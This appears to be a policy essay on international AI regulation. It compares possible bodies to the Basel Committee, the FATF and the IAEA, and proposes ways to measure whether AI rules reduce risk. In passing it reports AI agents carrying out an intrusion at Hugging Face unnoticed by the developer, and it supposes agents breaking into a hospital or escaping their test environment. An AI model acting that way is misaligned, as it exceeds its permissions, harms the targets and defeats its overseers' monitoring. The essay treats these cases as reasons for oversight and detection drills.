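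The United States and China, the two states with the most frontier AI developers, have talked mainly to each other. They held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. A written White House statement and an official Chinese summary both included the agreement.

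The new understanding on military AI is broader but less firm. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but it appeared in no written statement from the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The understanding also concerns armies, so it would not affect how a company tests a model.

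The plan for incidents and testing is more relevant to developers. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides would discuss good practice in testing advanced models and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). These aims are modest, but the two countries could pursue them without agreeing on a common law.

Trump's own position is unclear. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that after the meeting Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety and would work on them together. At the summit in Shenzhen, he had declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He may see a deal between two presidents as different from an international body. If so, he would reject the UN proposal but might accept a bilateral one.

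Trump also told reporters in September that the United States led China by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind. A government that believes it is ahead will expect to lose more than its rival from a shared limit on development, even if the limit would make both countries safer.

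China's public statements are more favourable to cooperation. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Yet it did not join the September call or the Paris call.

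Since 2023, China has required companies to carry out security assessments before offering many generative AI services to the public in China. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. For other countries, the most important part of a Chinese law would be how it treats published model weights. A law that covered only services offered inside China would leave Chinese developers free to publish the weights of a dangerous model for people abroad to use.

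Trade policy makes cooperation harder. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that American laboratories are the best defence. But OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, which contradicts his first claim.

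### A committee of regulators

The simplest international body would copy the Basel Committee. National AI agencies would agree on common tests, safeguards and reporting deadlines, then apply them under their own laws and review one another. This would need no treaty, and so no two-thirds vote in the US Senate, but Congress would have to give an agency the power to apply the common text. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could currently agree to a standard but not impose it on a developer.

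To join the committee, China would have to let its regulators share test results and accept foreign reviewers. The committee could start without China, as the Basel Committee did in 1974. China joined that committee only in 2009. Its absence would leave a larger gap this time, because Chinese AI developers are already close to the frontier, whereas Chinese banks were not among the main international banks in 1974. Starting without China would at least give the other members a tested text to offer it.

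A committee can also be slow, and companies can influence it. Oatley describes how disputes between countries, and between large and small banks, delayed fixes to the 1988 standard. Lall (2009) blames the failure of Basel II on its capture by large international banks. Oatley proposes that countries agree only on broad objectives, write their own detailed rules and submit to reviews. One advantage for AI is that a country could update its tests without waiting for the others. The approach would work badly for measurements, because two agencies that test the same model differently cannot easily compare their results.

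### Certifying countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and his co-authors proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies or models. It would check whether each country had adequate rules for civilian AI and enforced them. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop selling that country specialised chips.

If a country let its developers skip outside testing, the organisation would withdraw the country's certificate. The country's software companies would lose customers in member countries, and its data centres would have trouble buying new chips. A lax rule would then cost the country money, and this financial penalty is the main thing a purely voluntary standard lacks. The Financial Action Task Force works similarly by warning banks about countries with weak laws against money laundering.

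The United States would have to change the purpose of its chip controls, which is now to keep China behind. Bessent has said that the United States "must stay ahead". Under certification, China could gain access to better chips by meeting a safety standard, and the United States could lose its own certificate. The present administration seems very unlikely to accept either.

China would have to let outsiders judge its enforcement in return for access to chips that it is trying to learn to make. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If so, access to foreign chips is a valuable reward now, but it will lose value as they catch up. Certification would do little about model weights already published, because customs checks cannot stop people from downloading them. It could still discourage a government from allowing future releases.

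### International inspectors

An inspecting agency would go further and check facts for itself, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. That agency can account for uranium and plutonium by weight, and treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. The closest AI equivalent is a large collection of chips. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. To finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need:

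10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400) = about 32,000 chips

Such a data centre would use tens of megawatts of electricity, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding it. But a run half that size, spread over a year, would need only about 4,000 chips. Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were being used for, because the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Doing this without seeing trade secrets is technically difficult. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one.

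The nuclear precedent also has a political weakness. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in member states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept them only voluntarily. An AI agency on the same terms could not require inspections in the countries with the most advanced models. To be useful, it would have to inspect American and Chinese data centres first, including some that do military work. The nuclear agency can refer violations to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can both veto action there.

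The institution in the September call could become an agency of this kind, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has endorsed it. A treaty would need a US president willing to sign it and, if every senator voted, 67 votes in the Senate. China would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most sensitive sites. Both governments might change their minds after a disaster, but it would then take years to train inspectors and agree on what they could see.

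### Where Washington and Beijing could start

The Basel Committee started with the narrow question of which country should supervise a bank's foreign offices, which it addressed in a 1975 paper. The common capital standard came 13 years later. The United States and China could also start narrowly, with the incident channel they have already agreed to set up. They would need to decide what counts as an incident, how many hours each side has to report one, and which officials would be on duty to respond.

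Suppose an AI agent from an American developer breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. A quick warning could help the hospital contain the damage and make the Chinese government less likely to mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. The two countries could exchange such warnings without slowing their research, sharing a model's design or accepting an outside authority. But developers can miss their own agents' intrusions for months, so both governments would also have to require developers to check for them.

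## Judging whether the rules have reduced risk

Bank regulators took twelve years to assess broadly whether Basel III had worked. The Basel Committee agreed the first part of the package in 2010 and published its *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* in December 2022. The Committee had much better data than any AI regulator will have for years, but it could show only that banks looked stronger, not that a crisis had become less likely.

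### What changed at the banks

The Committee used half-yearly figures from 377 banks in 26 jurisdictions, starting in 2011. Among the banks it could follow throughout, the average ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets rose from about 7% to about 13% by 2021. Most of the increase came from new capital rather than cuts in lending.

Banks might have raised that capital anyway, because the crisis had frightened their investors. To isolate the effect of the rules, the Committee compared banks that were weak when their country announced its version of the rules with banks that were already strong. The rules required weak banks to improve more, so their ratios should have risen faster, and they did. Over five years, a bank's ratio rose by an extra 0.18 percentage points for each point lower it had started, so a bank that started at 6% gained about 0.7 points more than one that started at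 10%.

That is a small part of a six-point rise. The method removes anything that affected all banks at once, including any such effect of the rules, so it cannot show how much of the general rise the rules caused. Weak banks may also have been catching up for other reasons. Japan is a useful check because Basel III applied only to its internationally active banks, which raised their ratios more than other Japanese banks did.

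Investors seem to have noticed the improvement. The yearly cost of insuring a bank's debt against default fell more for banks that had started with lower capital ratios, by an extra 0.07 percentage points for each point of difference. But only 46 banks had usable figures, and the capital rules had no clear effect on a second measure, Moody's estimate of each bank's chance of default.

The evidence on lending is mixed. Total lending grew in most countries, and the main test showed little difference in lending growth between weak and strong banks. But when the Committee counted from the date of the international announcement instead of the national one, lending grew significantly more slowly at the weaker banks. During the Covid-19 pandemic, banks with more capital lent more.

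Most of the analysis stops in 2019, after years of calm economies and low interest rates, and it leaves out the 2017 package. The pandemic was a harder test, but the Basel Committee's *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards* acknowledges that huge government support for the economy makes it difficult to tell what the rules contributed.

### How much capital lowers the chance of a crisis

Economists have tried to estimate the effect on crises directly. *The costs and benefits of bank capital* (2019), a review by a Basel Committee research group, uses this calculation:

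net benefit = (fall in the yearly chance of a crisis × cost of a crisis) − cost of dearer loans

Estimates of how much each extra percentage point of capital reduces the yearly chance of a crisis range from 0.03 to 1.7 percentage points, partly because studies define capital differently and make different assumptions about other reforms. The effect also depends heavily on the starting capital ratio. In the Committee's 2010 estimates, raising the ratio from 7% to 8% cut the yearly chance of a crisis by 1.6 points, but raising it from 12% to 13% cut it by only 0.2. According to the journal version, *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Capital*, the 2010 estimates put the yearly chance at 4.6% with a ratio of 7% and at 0.3% with a ratio of 15%.

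The choice of estimate can decide whether a rule looks worthwhile. The Committee's 2010 work put the median cost of a crisis at 63% of one year's GDP, and the cost of dearer loans at 0.09% of GDP a year for each extra point of capital. If that point cuts the chance of a crisis by 1.6 points, it saves about 1% of GDP a year, eleven times what it costs. If the cut is only 0.03 points, it saves 0.02% of GDP, about a fifth of what it costs. (The study with the lowest estimate also thought that dearer loans would cost less.)

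The review still finds that the benefits of more capital exceed the costs over a wide range of levels. Kress and his co-authors note that some estimates of the ideal capital ratio go as high as 31%. American regulators have cited the same research to defend a cut from 13.4% to about 12.9%. The estimates vary so much that regulators can find support for very different requirements.

*Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2021) uses the longest historical record, covering 17 countries since 1870. It found no link between higher capital and a lower risk of a banking crisis, but countries with better-capitalised banks recovered faster from crises. Banks may have held more capital when they expected trouble, which would hide a preventive effect. But if capital mainly speeds recovery, capital rules are a poor model for preventing AI harms that nobody can recover from.

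### Credit Suisse met its requirements

At the end of 2022 Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two big global banks, had common equity of 14.1% of its risk-weighted assets, well above its legal requirement. On 19 March 2023, with the bank close to insolvency, the authorities announced that UBS would take it over. *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), by the Swiss supervisor FINMA, attributes the crisis to years of scandals, losses and failed changes of strategy. Clients lost confidence in the bank even though it had raised more than 20 billion Swiss francs of new equity since 2011.

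Credit Suisse also met its liquidity requirements, which assume that a certain share of deposits will leave in a crisis. Suppose a bank has deposits of 100 and liquid assets of 15, and the rules assume that 10 of the deposits will leave within 30 days. Its reported ratio is a comfortable 150%. If depositors withdraw 20 in a week, the bank runs out of cash, even though it calculated the ratio correctly. At Credit Suisse, withdrawals far exceeded what the rules assumed, according to *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026) from the FSI, an international institute that trains bank supervisors. The bank's everyday payments had also used up many of the liquid assets it was counting on.

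The 14.1% figure was for the whole group, and the parent company was weaker. In 2017 FINMA had let the parent value its subsidiaries together when calculating its capital. Suppose a parent paid 10 for each of two subsidiaries, and one is now worth 14 and the other 6. If it values them separately, it must count the loss but not the gain, so it loses 4 of capital. It loses nothing if it values them together, because they are still worth the 20 it paid.

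*Swiss report fingers Finma on Credit Suisse capital ratio* says a parliamentary inquiry concluded that Credit Suisse would have breached its minimum requirements in 2022 without this relief. Bloomberg reported that the inquiry considered the relief legal but "inappropriate", and found that it had hidden the bank's true state and delayed corrective measures. The inquiry blamed the crisis itself on years of mismanagement (Swiss Parliament, 2024).

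Credit Suisse's failure shows that a company can satisfy a rule and remain in danger. It does not show that capital requirements are useless, since the bank might have collapsed years earlier with less capital. A rule may be designed for too mild an emergency, or apply to the group when the weakness is in one company. It may also leave out a loss, as with Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, or rely on the company's own optimistic estimates, as with the German banks' risk weights.

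### Activity outside the rules

Stricter bank rules could also push risky lending towards firms that the rules do not cover. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which monitors the world's financial system, found that investment funds and other non-banks grew by 9.4% in 2024, twice as fast as banks. Non-banks held 51% of global financial assets, or $256.8 trillion.

These figures do not show that bank rules caused the growth. They count shares and bonds as well as loans, rising asset prices pushed them up, and the non-banks' share was about the same before the pandemic. Kress and his co-authors add that American banks' share of lending to households and companies has been broadly stable since 2000, and that it rose between 2011 and 2016, while capital rules were tightening. They also argue that moving a risk from a heavily indebted bank to a less indebted fund can make the system safer.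 The Financial Stability Board found severe gaps in the data on private credit (loans that investment funds and similar firms make directly to companies), so some of the movement of risk out of banks may be hard to see.

An AI regulator could measure the equivalent more easily, by counting and publishing each year how many of the 20 most capable models fall within its rules. If the number dropped from 18 to 11, the rules would be protecting people less, even if every covered developer complied. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less computation than the thresholds in American state laws, although nothing suggests that the company designed them to avoid the law.

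### What five years without a catastrophe would prove

If five years pass under new AI laws without a catastrophe, their supporters will probably credit the laws. The clean record would be very weak evidence. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year. The chance of five clean years in a row is (1 − p)^5. To find the highest p that is still consistent with the record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

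(1 − p)^5 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = about 45%

So five clean years rule out only a yearly chance above 45%. The true figure may be much lower, but a clean record, like the ten-year loss record in the bank formula, barely distinguishes between lower figures. With a yearly chance of 10%, for example, the probability of five clean years is still 59%.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly chance still consistent with the record |
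|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the chance of a catastrophe stays the same from year to year. AI models change every few months, so a safe year with the models of 2027 is little evidence that those of 2031 will be safe. And a catastrophe that nobody survives would never appear in the record, because no one would be left to add it.

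### Measures that do not wait for a disaster

Regulators therefore need to measure things that happen often enough to count. The simplest measure is whether developers keep the promises in their safety frameworks. California forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so falsely claiming to have kept a promise can break the law. An outside reviewer could list every promise specific enough to check and count how many the developer kept. But a score of 95% would be misleading if the developer kept 38 out of 40 promises and one of the two it broke was to test for biological risk before release. The reviewer should name the broken promises and list any that the developer weakened during the year.

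A better test is whether a developer's predictions came true. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California an assessment of the risks from using their models internally (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Officials could compare each assessment with what happened next. If a company judged that its agents could not leave their test environment and they left it a month later, the judgement was wrong, however well documented. Economists found the German banks' bias in the same way, by comparing estimated defaults with actual ones.

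Regulators could also count how many audit findings developers fix on time, but this count can miss faults that remain elsewhere in the organisation, as Credit Suisse shows. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA inspected the bank 108 times and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. The bank always formally addressed weaknesses in its controls, but often fixed a fault in one department while the same weakness remained in another. Until just before the takeover, its outside audit firm confirmed that it met its licence conditions. An AI regulator should therefore track how often a fault comes back, including in other teams and later models.

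Counts of incidents and near misses are harder to interpret, because a company that monitors more closely will find more. Examiners could correct for this by repeating the harmless-intruder drill and counting how many of the planted intrusions the company detects. Suppose staff catch half of the planted intrusions in the first year and also find 20 real ones. There were probably about 40 real ones in total. In the second year they catch 90% of the planted ones and find 36 real ones, which again suggests a total of about 40. Reported incidents have risen by 80% because the company's monitoring improved, while the actual number of intrusions has probably stayed about the same. This correction works only if the planted intrusions are about as hard to detect as real ones.

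The regulator should publish the rate of incidents as well as the total. If there are 40 intrusions in 10 million agent runs one year and 40 in 40 million runs the next, each run has become safer, but the public has faced just as many intrusions. California's emergency office will publish combined incident statistics every year, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. Those statistics will leave out many near misses, because the state's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death or injury.

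The same drills would show how long a company takes to notice and halt a model. Regulators should look at the slowest result as well as the average, since a single slow response could allow a disaster.

They could also record who found each serious problem first. Hugging Face announced the July 2026 intrusion before OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert, which reflects badly on the monitoring. But a rising share of discoveries by outsiders may only mean that the developer has given them better access.

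If the developer and an outside team search separately, the overlap between their results can even suggest how many problems both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. Suppose the developer finds 30 weaknesses in a model, the outsiders find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The outsiders found half of the weaknesses on their list without knowing that the developer had found them too, so the developer has probably found about half of all the weaknesses:

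30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60 weaknesses in total

Together, the two teams have found 40 different weaknesses, which leaves about 20 that nobody has found. If both teams tend to look in the same places, the overlap will be too large, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate will also leave out weaknesses that neither team knows how to look for.

All of these measures concern one company at a time. Mehta proposes a government clearing house that would pass reports of new dangers to specialist groups, each with a response prepared in advance, and would run exercises to test the system. A useful measure of such a system would be the number of days between the first report of a weakness and the last developer's repair. If the same trick defeats two companies' safeguards, and one blocks it in three days while the other takes 40, the public is exposed for 40 days.

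### Finding out whether the law made the difference

These measures could all improve for reasons unrelated to the law, such as better monitoring software or pressure from customers. The Basel Committee could compare nearly 200 banks in its main tests, but an AI regulator might have only five developers to compare. It also can't easily compare states or countries, because developers release the same models in most of them.

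An AI regulator can at least copy the Basel Committee's practice of collecting figures before a rule applies. If New York and Illinois start measuring detection times and repeated faults only after their laws take effect in January 2027, they will have no earlier figures for comparison. Developers could supply some earlier figures from old logs if someone tells them to keep those logs.

Someone other than the regulator should judge whether the rules have reduced risk. In its first account of the Credit Suisse failure, FINMA (2023) said that it had exhausted its legal powers. A year later the parliamentary inquiry criticised the capital relief that FINMA had granted, and FINMA (2024) responded that it understood the criticism. Switzerland held that inquiry only after the bank had failed. An AI law could schedule an independent inquiry in advance and give the investigators access to the regulator's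 files as well as the developers'.
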